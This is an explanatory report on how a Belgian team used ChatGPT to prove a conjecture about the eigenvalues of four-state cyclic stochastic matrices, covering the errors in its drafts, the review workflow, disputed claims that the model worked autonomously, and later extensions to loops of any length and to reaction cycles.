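The first is the error in the formula arctan(b/(a − α)), which gives the wrong angle when α exceeds a. For λ = 0.3 + 0.4i and α = 0.6, it gives −53.13 degrees instead of 126.87.

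The printed text of draft A does not contain this mistake. It defines the angle directly as the argument of a complex number and converts it back with a cotangent. The faulty formula appears in draft C, which uses it to prove that the angle falls steadily as the chance of moving on, 1 − α, rises. The conclusion is true, but the argument fails because b/(a − α) jumps from plus to minus infinity as α passes a. Draft D and the May paper by Vagenende and colleagues repeat the formula.

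So an error of the type flagged in Transcripts 3 and 6 got through the later reviews and into the paper, where it was harmless.

### A construction that could leave the feasible set

Lemma 2 in the drafts covers the case 3m + M ≤ 2π, where Ψ has no upper bound. As one angle u approaches M, the other three each equal (2π − u)/3, and they must also stay below M for the list to belong to P.

The argument in Draft A wrongly bounds the other three angles above by (2π − M)/3, which is less than M. Because u is smaller than M, the three angles are larger than (2π − M)/3. For example, if m is 60 degrees, M is 95 degrees and u is 70 degrees, the other three are about 96.7 degrees each, which is more than M. They are less than M only when u exceeds 75 degrees.

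The repair restricts u to values sufficiently close to M, which is enough because the argument lets u approach M anyway. Verbeken and colleagues describe the error as the first "correctness-critical" bug, which appears when M is close to 90 degrees, and they place the repair in draft B.

Draft B repeats draft A's proof of the lemma, including the reversed inequality, and differs from A almost only in notation and cross-references. The condition that u be close enough to M first appears in draft C. Draft D, headed "Final version", keeps this condition but adds a new argument that the three angles are below M because they are less than (2π − m)/3, which is less than M. That last inequality is false in the example, where (2π − m)/3 is 100 degrees and M is 95 degrees. The May paper drops it.

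The written proof of Lemma 2 was wrong, but the bug was less serious than it was labeled and did not put the theorem at risk. The drafts use the lemma only to show that every point inside the region is an eigenvalue. Those points satisfy a + b < 1, which puts M above 135 degrees. The three equal angles are always below 120 degrees, so at these points they fit below M for every u. The angles in the example correspond to λ ≈ 0.87 + 1.50i, which is far outside the unit circle and so cannot be an eigenvalue.

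The new proof of the converse in the May paper does not need the lemma, but Vagenende and colleagues still include a repaired version of it.

### The majorization gap

The review in Transcript 2 found a gap in the "constrained Karamata/majorization step", which the authors call fatal but don't explain further. "Constrained" seems to refer to the requirement that every angle stay below M, which the list (U, m, m, m) does not always meet. A proof that overlooked this would assign a finite maximum to points where Ψ is unbounded. All four drafts avoid the problem by treating the two cases separately.

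The proof that this list majorizes every other list in P also took several drafts to complete. Draft A checks only that the largest angle is at most U and then asserts majorization. Draft C gives even less detail. Draft D writes out the three comparisons of partial sums, and the May paper keeps them.

### The lemma that took the most time

The drafts' Lemma 4, now Lemma 6.6, guarantees that Ψ has a finite maximum wherever G ≤ 0. To check it, the team wrote out a fully expanded version and opened a separate chat solely to look for hidden sign and quadrant errors. The model was not supposed to suggest a new structure.

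This review largely confirmed the argument and identified three things that earlier drafts had left unsaid:

- The discriminant of G allows a to lie anywhere from −1/2 to 1/6, so the conclusion about a needs the earlier result that a ≥ 0.
- The step from angles to tangents is valid only on an interval where the tangent increases, and the proof has to name that interval.
- Each squaring or cross-multiplication needs a line beforehand showing that the quantities involved are positive.

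The team added the missing lines and put the steps of the lemma into a fixed order: check the signs, transform the inequality, and only then square or multiply. This let each step be checked on its own and, according to the authors, kept later rewrites from breaking the lemma.

The review correctly includes 1/6 in its range for a, but draft D states that G is positive for every b when a is at least 1/6. This overlooks the rightmost point of the curve. The May paper repeats the error, which is harmless.

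The lemma has a shorter proof, which starts from the identity for |λ|⁶ − N. It could have been found from draft A onwards, but none of the drafts uses it. The review chat was unlikely to find it because its task was to test the existing steps.

### What the rewrites lost

According to the case study, rewriting a proof sometimes reintroduced errors elsewhere by changing notation or dropping sign conditions. Some drafts are also missing material from earlier ones.

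Draft C works out the second derivative of F line by line, but covers Lemma 4 in one short paragraph that asserts the two decisive comparisons without proof, although draft A had included the remainders that prove them, 32a³(1 + 2a) and 256a⁶. This is hard to reconcile with the authors' description of C as the first draft to discharge the critical obligations "end-to-end". Draft D restores the proof of Lemma 4, in seven steps with the algebra shown, but shortens the derivative to "a direct computation (as in the user's draft)". This leftover from the chat indicates that ChatGPT wrote the passage from a draft someone had pasted in, and that nobody removed the phrase before publication.

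The loss at the left edge is more substantial. Drafts A and B prove that the eigenvalues of the one-loop matrices reach every point of the curve between i and 0. Drafts C and D show only that these eigenvalues lie on the curve and run from one end to the other, and the May paper does the same. No single version therefore contains the most complete form of every step.

The largest change after draft D was the new proof that every interior point is an eigenvalue. None of the seven transcripts covers this proof, so the record doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to it. The team already knew the proof's main tool, star-convexity, from the 2025 article by Vagenende and colleagues.

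### Generate, referee, repair

The team settled into a loop in which ChatGPT generated a proof or a step, a review checked it for gaps, and the next round repaired only the faulty part. Verbeken and colleagues recommend turning every vague objection into a list of specific obligations, such as a domain to state, a sign to check or an endpoint to treat, which a reader can then tick off one by one.

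For reviews, the team pasted the current draft into a fresh chat, where the model could not rely on the earlier conversation, and asked for missing assumptions and unjustified steps. This worked well while the draft still had large gaps. Later, repeated requests for hypercritical reviews mostly produced comments on style and occasionally objections to correct steps. The team concluded that such reviews are useful at checkpoints but should not continue indefinitely.

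When a review found a gap, the team often gave the same problem to several independent chats and treated the answers as competing patches. It rejected patches that depended on unstated case distinctions or skipped algebra. It adopted a patch if someone could check it independently, or if independent sessions arrived at the same one. The second criterion is weaker because the sessions all used the same model, which can repeat a mistake, so their agreement doesn't verify the mathematics. The list of transcripts doesn't identify which chats produced rejected patches, so an outside reader can't judge how often the model's repairs failed.

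To avoid introducing new errors when fixing old ones, the team saved each version and rechecked the steps that depended on a change. It also often asked ChatGPT for proofs in the style of Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who proposed writing a proof as a hierarchy of numbered claims. Each claim has its own short proof, which names the earlier claims it uses, so the reader can see which claims to recheck when one changes. Draft D follows this style loosely, with numbered steps inside longer passages of prose.

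*A First Proof Sprint* (2026), an account of attempts at ten problems, supports this practice. It also used maps of which steps depend on which, and it reports that checking a step together with its immediate neighbours gave better-calibrated judgements than reviewing a whole draft at once. The false inequality in draft D fits that finding, since it is one line in a long document and is easy to refute when read by itself.

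### How the team checked the proof

According to the case study's statement of contributions, Verbeken built the proof with ChatGPT. He then reviewed and validated the final version with Vagenende and Guerry, who are not credited with building it. Algaba and Verbeken drafted the case study, and all five authors, including Ginis, revised it. In the May paper, Vagenende and colleagues disclose "partial assistance from a large language model" and refer readers to the case study for details.

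Most of the human time went into a few technical points: quadrants, signs before squaring, endpoints and long expansions. The authors don't report the hours spent or the number of chats. In VUB's press release, *ChatGPT can autonomously provide mathematical proofs*, Algaba describes human verification as the new bottleneck now that candidate proofs are quicker to produce.

Verbeken and colleagues did not try to formalize the proof, which would have meant rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer could check every inference. They acknowledge that this would give a stronger guarantee. But they would have had to encode the trigonometric optimization, the convexity and majorization arguments and a long series of inequalities, and they considered this engineering outside the scope of a case study. They also wanted a proof for people to read, and formalization would have produced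 a proof script.

The shortage of checkers extends beyond this project. Physics World reports that too few people have the skills to check the proofs AI systems now produce, and describes automatic translation into Lean as a possible remedy.

Even a much smaller amount of automation would have helped. The paper recommends using computer algebra for expansions and certified software for inequalities, but the only computer check listed with the transcripts is the Python work in Transcript 1. The discriminant of G, the key factorization and the remainders 32a³(1 + 2a) and 256a⁶ all follow from polynomial identities that computer algebra can verify in moments.

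Numerical tests at single points would have exposed the errors in the arctangent formula, the extra inequality in draft D, and the claim about a = 1/6.

The authors also limit what they infer from the result. They studied one problem, which had an explicit conjectured boundary and a known method that suited it, and they did not test the workflow on problems that lacked these. Their first recommendation to others is to choose a problem for which they can already state the theorem they hope to prove.

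## Is it accurate to say that ChatGPT proved the conjecture?

This is only partly accurate. ChatGPT proposed the plan of the proof and drafted much of the argument, but people gave it the target theorem and a method to start from, and they had to correct its drafts. It would be more accurate to say that Brecht Verbeken and ChatGPT proved the conjecture together. The case study similarly states that Verbeken "co-constructed the proof" with the model's assistance.

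### What the university, the press and the papers claimed

On 16 March 2026, about three weeks after the case study appeared, VUB announced in a press release that ChatGPT-5.2 "could independently solve a mathematical problem". News sites repeated the claim. SciTechDaily reported that the model solved the problem "on its own", and Adrien wrote in *A first*, on the site Techno-Science, that it did so "autonomously". In May, Vagenende and colleagues acknowledged only "partial assistance", which they said they mentioned purely as a disclosure.

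| Account | ChatGPT's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Verbeken and colleagues, February | "most useful for high-level proof search" | "essential for correctness-critical closure" |
| VUB release, March | solved the problem "independently" | "minimal human intervention" in the structure, but "crucial" for the final verification |
| SciTechDaily | solved the problem "on its own" | made sure that the reasoning was correct and complete |
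| Vagenende and colleagues, May | "partial assistance" | verified the critical steps |

All four accounts mention human checking, so they disagree mainly about whether the model worked independently. The release seems inconsistent on this, since a model that needs experts to close the gaps in its proof has not solved the problem independently. VUB's boldest claim, that the lab is "one of the first" to show that a commercial model can independently develop original proofs, comes from a "short description" of the work. The abstract of the case study does not make this claim.

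The May paper somewhat understates ChatGPT's role. Its phrase "partial assistance" is accurate, but readers will learn that the plan for the proof came from ChatGPT only if they follow the reference to the case study.

Some of SciTechDaily's readers noticed the discrepancy. One quoted the article's line about seven chat sessions and four versions of the argument, and asked how that counted as ChatGPT solving the problem alone.

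### Was it a geometry problem?

The Roya News headline *ChatGPT Solves Previously Unproven Geometry Problem* wrongly places the conjecture in geometry. Conjecture 20 is about the eigenvalues of matrices, a topic in linear algebra. Vagenende and colleagues list their paper under the standard subject codes for eigenvalues and for stochastic matrices.

The geometry label has some basis, because the answer is a region of the plane with a curved edge, the proof uses angles, and Verbeken and colleagues call Dmitriev and Dynkin's approach a geometric method. But complex numbers are always points in a plane, so by that standard almost any question about them would count as geometry.

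VUB's release doesn't use the word. It explains at some length what a conjecture is but not what this one states, so a journalist working from it had little information about the problem itself. Another SciTechDaily reader complained that the article never explained what the proof was about.

### Was it a first?

Roya News also called the work the "first evidence" that a commercial language model can independently produce original proofs. There are earlier examples, and the best documented involve problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand open questions that vary widely in difficulty.

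By 4 January 2026, about seven weeks before the VUB case study, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Barreto then had another AI tool certify the logic, and that nobody could find an earlier proof. The model was available to the public, although not on every paid plan. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the two had started in late 2025 with a free version of ChatGPT, and that an AI researcher later gave them Pro subscriptions.

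In February 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* counted about 100 Erdős problems that had moved to the "solved" column with help from AI since October. In most cases the AI had found a forgotten solution in the literature, but in at least two a language model had constructed an original proof with little human input.

"One of the first" is therefore fair if it allows for a few months' difference, but "a first" is wrong. Verbeken and colleagues cite the work on Erdős problems in their introduction and make the narrower claim that their account lets outsiders follow the revisions of a proof made with an ordinary subscription. The name "vibe-proving" was not new either. In September 2025, a user proposed making "vibe proving a better experience" in a discussion of writing computer-checkable proofs with AI tools (Lean Zulip chat archive, 2025).

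Priority claims in this area have a poor record. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone, number 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. A conjecture from 2024 is less likely to have a forgotten solution. But two years without a proof is weak evidence that a problem is hard, because few people may have tried it.

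### How much of the plan was in the prompt?

The best argument for crediting ChatGPT is that the May paper still follows the outline in the model's first surviving reply. The reviews found only local faults, none of which forced a change of approach. A human colleague who had contributed as much would expect to be a co-author. Verbeken, who had long suspected that ChatGPT could help with unsolved problems, said in the release that he was surprised "at how efficiently that worked out".

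However, the prompt already supplied much of what the proof needed. It named Dmitriev and Dynkin's method and contained the target theorem, including the matrices that reach each edge of the region. Those matrices have four equal angles on the right edge, where Jensen's inequality becomes an equality, and three minimal angles on the left edge, where Karamata's does. Someone who knew the method and had this theorem could have worked backwards to both inequalities.

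ChatGPT still had to put together the argument for this family of matrices and connect the maximum of Ψ to the curve G = 0. That is real mathematical work, but much less than finding the boundary or the method would have been.

The VUB team knew which theorem it wanted and which method might work, but it had no proof, so it could not have led the model step by step to one. One SciTechDaily reader compared the chats to the dialogue by Plato in which leading questions bring an uneducated slave boy to a mathematical result. That comparison goes too far, because the questioner in the dialogue knows the answer.

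The case study's list of contributions makes the repairs look easier to divide between people and ChatGPT than they are. Verbeken and colleagues credit people with the final work on signs, angles and algebra, citing Transcripts 5 and 6. In both chats ChatGPT reviewed a draft, so the model both introduced faults and helped find them. People decided which objections were valid and which patches to accept, and only they could vouch for the result.

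### What the record cannot show

The missing chats with ChatGPT-5.1 make it harder to assign credit, because the team reconstructed the prompts when it already knew which approach had worked. Even an honest reconstruction may leave out false starts and corrections, so Transcript 1 can't show how much the team originally had to steer ChatGPT toward the plan.

The team also ran no comparisons to measure how much its hints contributed. It could have given ChatGPT the conjecture without the method, or without the stronger target theorem, and counted how often fresh chats found a workable plan. This test is harder to run cleanly now because four drafts of the proof are online and newer models may have trained on them.

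No one tested whether people could have found the proof without ChatGPT. In the comments on SciTechDaily, one reader asserts that the researchers could have, and another that they never would have. The first claim seems more plausible because the team knew the 1946 method and most of the algebra is at school level. If so, ChatGPT's main contribution was speed, but the time saved can't be estimated from the case study, which doesn't report working hours.

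The model's success rate is unknown too, because the team did not report how the model did on other problems. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. According to Quanta Magazine, this produced four new solutions and turned up nine old ones that people had forgotten. A reader who knew about the four new solutions but not the 700 attempts would have a very different idea of what the model could do.

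The First Proof project, which tested AI on research problems, came closer to a controlled experiment. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posed ten small theorems that they had proved but not published, and allowed about a week for answers. The results came out on 14 February, a week before the VUB case study. Scientific American reported that none of the language models came close to solving all ten. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that a model will offer a confident solution about 90% of the time, and the mathematician Daniel Litt found most of the circulating proofs bogus.

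Even there, human help makes it harder to tell what the model did on its own. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes the company's supervision as limited, but its staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies, asked for clearer proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems.

The organisers tightened the test for the second batch in June. They tested the AI systems themselves, and *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) links to the human solutions, the AI solutions, the referees' reports and the logs. The best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that in the third batch, in October, a wrong solution could lose points while a blank one scored zero. This scoring reflects the work of reading incorrect proofs, which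 Verbeken and colleagues found to be the main burden in their own project.

The VUB record, by comparison, documents a single success, and the number of attempts behind it is unknown. But nobody knew a proof of Conjecture 20 when the work began, which is an advantage over First Proof.

### Does the proof go beyond the training data?

Vincent Ginis, a VUB professor and co-author of the case study, said in the press release that people often think the creativity of AI systems is "fundamentally limited to reformulations of their training data". He said he was glad the team's work could help dispel this misconception.

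Whether it does depends on what counts as a reformulation. If the word means repeating a known proof in different words, the result is good evidence against the view Ginis criticises, because no proof of the conjecture was known. But if it includes adapting a known method to a new case, the result fits that view quite well. Verbeken and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy "stayed within a classical Dmitriev–Dynkin/Jensen–Karamata template". The model also didn't have to find the method in its training data, since the prompt named it.

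The proof adapts a known method, but so does plenty of good mathematics by people, so this is no reason to dismiss it. It does make the proof a weak test of originality. The First Proof organisers looked for problems that needed more than a mix of standard techniques. Once someone has named the technique, Conjecture 20 comes close to the kind of problem they tried to avoid.

Other results from 2026 support Ginis better. Price obtained a solution to Erdős problem 1196 from ChatGPT, and Nature reported that its strategy, unlike those of earlier AI solutions, surprised specialists. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the question. The mathematician Timothy Gowers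 wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation, and that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that standard.

### How the result compares with those of late 2026

When the VUB case study appeared, Scientific American still described AI as "nowhere near" solving major open problems. By December 2026, AI had solved several, all far harder than Conjecture 20. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow in September, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof's 17 million lines of code a day later. That same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved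 a 1979 conjecture in complexity theory, that the classes VP and VNP differ, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also proved the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory, as Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports.

There is no agreed way to assign credit for the harder results. The unit distance paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, collects reactions to Alpöge's proof. Scientific American credited an "Anthropic mathematician" in its headline, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credited "the stochastic parrots", a mocking name for language models. Torres also cites Quanta Magazine's distinction between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October,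 most of which took a single prompt. The VUB proof, which needed expert hints and repeated repairs, is much closer to Alpöge's way of working.

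## What does the theorem settle, and what has been built on it?

Vagenende and colleagues determined which individual numbers can be eigenvalues of a 4-cycle matrix. Their theorem does not determine which four numbers can occur together, and it covers only one pattern of zeros. Verbeken and Ginis have since extended the result to cycles of any length and applied it to one-way chemical cycles.

### How much Ran and Teng already had

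The conjecture is older than the 2024 article. Ran and Teng stated it in the slides for a 2022 talk, *The nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem with prescribed zero patterns in low dimensions*, and supported it with a plot of the eigenvalues of 10,000 random 4-cycle matrices.

They also mixed the one-loop matrices with the identity matrix, as Vagenende and colleagues later did, and concluded that this "fills out the region". The slides contain no proof that the segments from the curve to 1 pass through every point of the region, but that proof is short.

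Ran and Teng already had most of the converse, and the hard part left was to prove that no eigenvalue lies outside the region. The step from the conjecture to the complete region is therefore smaller than the account by Verbeken and colleagues suggests.

### One eigenvalue at a time

If a 4-cycle matrix has a nonreal eigenvalue, its other eigenvalues are the complex conjugate of that eigenvalue, 1, and one more real number. The theorem does not determine which real numbers can occur with which conjugate pairs.

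A nonreal eigenvalue on the right edge of the region determines the other eigenvalues. For example, only the uniform matrix with holding probability 1/2 has the eigenvalue (1+i)/2, and its fourth eigenvalue is 0. The numbers 1, (1+i)/2, (1−i)/2 and 1/2 therefore all belong to the region, but no 4-cycle matrix has all four as eigenvalues. This restriction doesn't depend on the zeros in the matrix, because any 4×4 stochastic matrix with the eigenvalue (1+i)/2 has 0 as its fourth eigenvalue. That follows from a theorem Verbeken and Ginis (2026) proved in *Spectra of stochastic matrices with a Toeplitz interior*. For n ≥ 4, if a nonreal point lies between the ends of a boundary arc of Kn and is not an eigenvalue of any smaller stochastic matrix, then every n×n stochastic matrix with that eigenvalue has the same other eigenvalues.

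Inside the region, the fourth eigenvalue r can vary for a given pair. For 0.3 ± 0.4i, it can be any number from −5/17, about −0.294, to about −0.204. The lower limit holds because e₃, the sum of the products of the holding probabilities taken three at a time, equals 0.25 + 0.85r and cannot be negative. Above the upper limit, no four real holding probabilities produce the required characteristic equation. The two matrices found earlier for 0.3 + 0.4i have the values of r at the two ends of this range. Solving the whole-list problem for the loop would require finding such a range for every pair, as well as the possible lists of four real eigenvalues.

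In the Toeplitz paper, Verbeken and Ginis show how much the two questions differ for stochastic matrices in general. They start with matrices in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place, then let some rows at the top and bottom vary freely. With four states, freeing the first and last rows is enough to obtain every point of K4 as an eigenvalue, but obtaining every possible list of four eigenvalues requires freeing all the rows.

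The VUB group has answered both questions for small matrices in another family, the monotone stochastic matrices, where starting from a higher state never lowers the chance of ending up above a given level. In *Eigenvalue regions and realising monotone stochastic matrices*, Vagenende, Verbeken and Guerry (2025) found the region of single eigenvalues for matrices up to size three and the pairs of eigenvalues that can accompany the eigenvalue 1 in a 3×3 matrix.

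### One pattern of zeros

The region depends heavily on where the zeros are, as several three-state examples in Ran and Teng's slides show. If a 3×3 matrix has two zeros on its diagonal and no others, its nonreal eigenvalues a + bi lie inside the circle (a + 1)² + b² = 1. The one-way loop of three, whose zeros are elsewhere, has its nonreal eigenvalues on or outside the same circle. If the matrix has only one zero and it is on the diagonal, the nonreal eigenvalues satisfy a + b² < 1/4.

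Ran and Teng could give such conditions for every 3×3 pattern, but wrote that "in dimension four almost everything is still open". The 2026 theorem settles one 4×4 pattern and the patterns that differ from it only in how the states are numbered.

The theorem also does not settle Ran and Teng's other conjecture for four states, which neither the 4-cycle paper nor its extension to longer loops addresses.

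### Loops of any length

Verbeken and Ginis posted their extension in June 2026 and revised it in September. It covers every one-way loop of n ≥ 3 states. Its proof begins the same way as the four-state proof and does not use Karpelevich's theorem.

The main new difficulty is the sum of the angles, which had to be 2π with four states but can be 2πk with n states, for any positive whole number k below n/2. A loop of five or six states therefore allows both 2π and 4π. Here k is the number of times the eigenvector's scores turn around zero while the chain goes round its loop once.

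For each k, convexity again gives two edges. Equal angles give the uniform matrices, whose eigenvalues run along the straight segment from 1 to the root of unity exp(2πik/n). Angles that are as unequal as possible give the one-loop matrices, whose eigenvalues run along an arc from that root of unity to 0. Each k has its own region, and the full region is the union of these. Parts of some edges lie inside the region of another k.

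To find the visible parts, Verbeken and Ginis follow rays from the point 1. On each ray, the eigenvalues for a given k fill a stretch that begins next to 1. Seen from 0, its far end is at an angle above (2k − 1)π/(n − 1) and at most 2πk/n. These ranges do not overlap, and they move up as k increases. Since the angle seen from 0 grows as a point moves away from 1 along the ray, the stretch for the largest k on that ray extends furthest from 1.

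A given k first occurs on the ray from 1 through exp(2πik/n). As the ray turns towards the negative real axis, its far end follows one arc until the ray passes through the next root of unity. The far end then jumps outwards, adding a straight segment to the boundary. The boundary therefore alternates between segments from uniform matrices and arcs from one-loop matrices.

Each arc is also tangent to the segment that ends at the root of unity where the arc starts. With four states, the curve G = 0 is tangent to the line a + b = 1 at i, which is why the permitted strip between them is so thin.

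### A direct test

A number λ = a + ib with b > 0 can be tested without drawing the boundary. As before, m and M are the angles of λ seen from 0 and from 1.

1. If M is below 90° + 180°/n, λ is not an eigenvalue of any loop of n states.
2. Otherwise, round n(M/180° − 1/2) down to a whole number k.
3. λ is an eigenvalue exactly when m ≤ 360°·k/n and at least one of two further conditions holds: M ≤ 360°·k − (n − 1)m, or Gₙ(a,b) ≥ 0.

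The polynomial Gₙ is zero where the formula for the holding probability of a one-loop matrix gives a real number. With r = a² + b², the first three are:

```
n = 3:   r + 2a
n = 4:   r² + 2ar + 3a² − b²
n = 5:   r³ + 2ar² + (3a² − b²)r + 4a³ − 4ab²
```

For n = 3, setting the polynomial to zero gives the circle (a + 1)² + b² = 1. For n = 4, the polynomial is the G of Conjecture 20 with the square expanded, and the test reduces to the known theorem. Step 1 then requires a + b ≤ 1, k is always 1, and m ≤ 90° means a ≥ 0. By Lemma 6.6 of the 4-cycle paper, G is positive whenever M ≤ 360° − 3m, so only G ≥ 0 remains to be checked.

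With five states the boundary has its first inner corner. In the upper half-plane it consists of four pieces:

| Piece | From | To | Matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| segment | 1 | 0.309 + 0.951i | uniform |
| arc | 0.309 + 0.951i | 0.217 + 0.254i | one-loop |
| segment | 0.217 + 0.254i | −0.809 + 0.588i | uniform |
| arc | −0.809 + 0.588i | 0 | one-loop |

Two different chains have the eigenvalue at the inner corner. The first leaves each state with probability 0.433 at each step, and its scores turn around zero twice per circuit. The second stays in one state for about 98 steps on average but always leaves the others after one step, and its scores turn around zero once per circuit.

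The sign of G₅ alone no longer determines whether a number is an eigenvalue of a loop of five. For example, 0.05 + 0.1i is an eigenvalue of such a loop, even though G₅ is about −0.0015 there. The test gives k = 2 for this number, and the angle condition M ≤ 720° − 4m holds easily.

A longer loop can also exclude eigenvalues that a shorter one allows. The number 0.1 + 0.5i, which Conjecture 20 excludes for four states, is an eigenvalue of the loop of three with holding probabilities of about 0.563, 0.318 and 0.318. Using each of these probabilities twice gives a loop of six with the same eigenvalue, because this squares both sides of the product equation. Applying the test to other lengths shows that 0.1 + 0.5i is impossible with four or five states and possible with any number from six up.

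### The declared use of AI

Verbeken and Ginis declare that they used ChatGPT 5.5 to help organize and present the proof, prepare the document and write code for the figures, and ChatGPT 6 Astra for rewriting. They say they reviewed the mathematical arguments and take responsibility for the content. ChatGPT's main contribution to the 4-cycle theorem was the proof strategy, but the declaration does not credit a model with the strategy for this proof. However, "proof organization" is vague, and the paper includes no transcripts.

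Verbeken also thanks Vagenende, first author on the 4-cycle paper, and describes the general argument as independently developed but "heavily indebted" to that result. Part of ChatGPT's contribution carried over, because the general argument uses the same angles, convex function and two extreme families.

### How fast must a reaction cycle run?

Suppose a molecule passes through n forms in a fixed order and returns to the first. It leaves form j at rate rⱼ, so it spends time 1/rⱼ there on average. Time is now continuous, and the eigenvalues belong to a matrix of rates called the generator. A nonreal eigenvalue −d + iω describes an oscillation with angular frequency ω whose amplitude decays at rate d.

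To apply the theorem, choose a number c at least as large as every rate, and imagine a clock that ticks at random moments, c times per unit of time on average. At each tick the molecule moves on with probability rⱼ/c and otherwise waits. From tick to tick this is a loop of n states with holding probabilities 1 − rⱼ/c, and the eigenvalue −d + iω of the generator becomes

λ = 1 + (−d + iω)/c.

As c increases, λ slides along a ray towards 1. If the ray misses the region, no choice of rates produces the oscillation. The ray meets the region exactly when

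ω/d ≤ cot(π/n).

This limit is about 0.577 for three stages and 1 for four. It agrees with the classical bound of Dmitriev and Dynkin, so it is not new. The oscillation completes ω/(2πd) periods in the time it takes to shrink by a factor of e, so completing one full period in that time requires at least 20 stages.

The n-cycle theorem also gives the speed the reactions need. The smallest possible value for the largest rate is the c that puts λ at the farthest point of the region along its ray. The boundary matrix at that point also gives the individual rates. Every stage runs at rate c, except that one may be slower.

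For three stages, the smallest c can be found by hand. Take the eigenvalue −1 + i/2. The generator's other eigenvalues are −1 − i/2 and 0, so comparing coefficients in the characteristic equation gives

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 2 and r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₁ = 5/4.

Let r₃ = c be the largest rate. The product (c − r₁)(c − r₂) cannot be negative, and substituting the two equations into it gives 3c² − 4c + 5/4 ≥ 0. The quadratic is zero at 1/2 and 5/6, so c is at most 1/2 or at least 5/6. Since the three rates add up to 2, c is at least 2/3, and therefore c ≥ 5/6. The rates 1/3, 5/6 and 5/6 satisfy both equations, so the minimum of c is 5/6.

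If the molecule can also step backwards, it can have the same oscillation with a lower maximum leaving rate. If it moves forwards at rate 0.622 and backwards at rate 0.045 from every form, the total rate of leaving each form is 2/3, and the nonreal eigenvalues are again −1 ± i/2. No three-state chain with these eigenvalues can have a lower maximum, because its three leaving rates must add up to 2. Forbidding backward steps raises the smallest possible maximum rate by a quarter.

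For the four-stage eigenvalue −0.7 + 0.4i, the realization recipe has already done the work. With c = 1, λ is 0.3 + 0.4i. The ray from 1 through this point leaves the region at about 0.163 + 0.478i, which corresponds to

c ≈ 0.837.

The rates are about 0.094, 0.837, 0.837 and 0.837, each equal to 1 minus a holding probability from the recipe. If no stage can have a rate above 0.8, a one-way cycle of four stages cannot have this oscillation.

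The theorem does not guarantee that the chosen oscillation is the slowest part of the process to fade. In this example it is, because the part corresponding to the only other nonzero eigenvalue, about −1.204, decays faster.

*Cycle affinity and winding localize eigenvalues of Markov generators* (2026), by Kolchinsky, Ohga and Ito, established related limits at about the same time. It bounds the eigenvalues of continuous-time chains that may also move backwards. According to Verbeken and Ginis, the bounds depend on how strongly a cycle is driven in one direction and on how often the eigenvector turns around zero. The proof for a single cycle also applies Jensen's inequality to a convex logarithmic expression. These bounds cover far more chains, but they are less exact for one-way loops. For a loop with three stages and rates of at most 3/4, they do not rule out the eigenvalue −1 + i/2, although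 it requires at least one rate of 5/6 or more.

### Beyond a single loop

The angle method needs a single product on each side of the equation, and branching chains usually lack this form. Verbeken and Ginis examine a chain that leaves a hub state by one of two routes and then returns to it. If the routes have the same length and matching holding probabilities, the nonreal eigenvalues are exactly those of a single loop. This is because treating corresponding states on the two routes as one state gives an ordinary loop, and the differences between the routes add only real eigenvalues.

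If the routes differ, the characteristic equation contains a sum of two products. Angles do not add when complex numbers are summed, so the conditions on total angle and total logarithm can no longer be used. This already happens with four states, when one route has a single stage and the other has two. The proof of Conjecture 20 does not extend directly to that pattern of zeros.

The convexity argument has been more useful in the proof of Karpelevich's theorem by invariant polygons, where the stochastic matrices have no prescribed zeros. Karpelevich used geometry to make the coefficients of the product equation equal before deriving it. Verbeken and Ginis replace this step by letting the coefficients differ, like the holding probabilities in a loop, and using Jensen's inequality to show that the eigenvalue is furthest from 0 when the coefficients are equal.

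They suggest trying such product equations next on doubly stochastic matrices, larger monotone matrices and matrices with many zeros, but expect each case to need new arguments. *The Eigenvalue Region of a Family of Markov Chains* (2026), which cites the n-cycle paper, takes a further step by studying chains in which only two states have a random next move. The one-loop matrices on the left edge of the 4-cycle region have only one such state.
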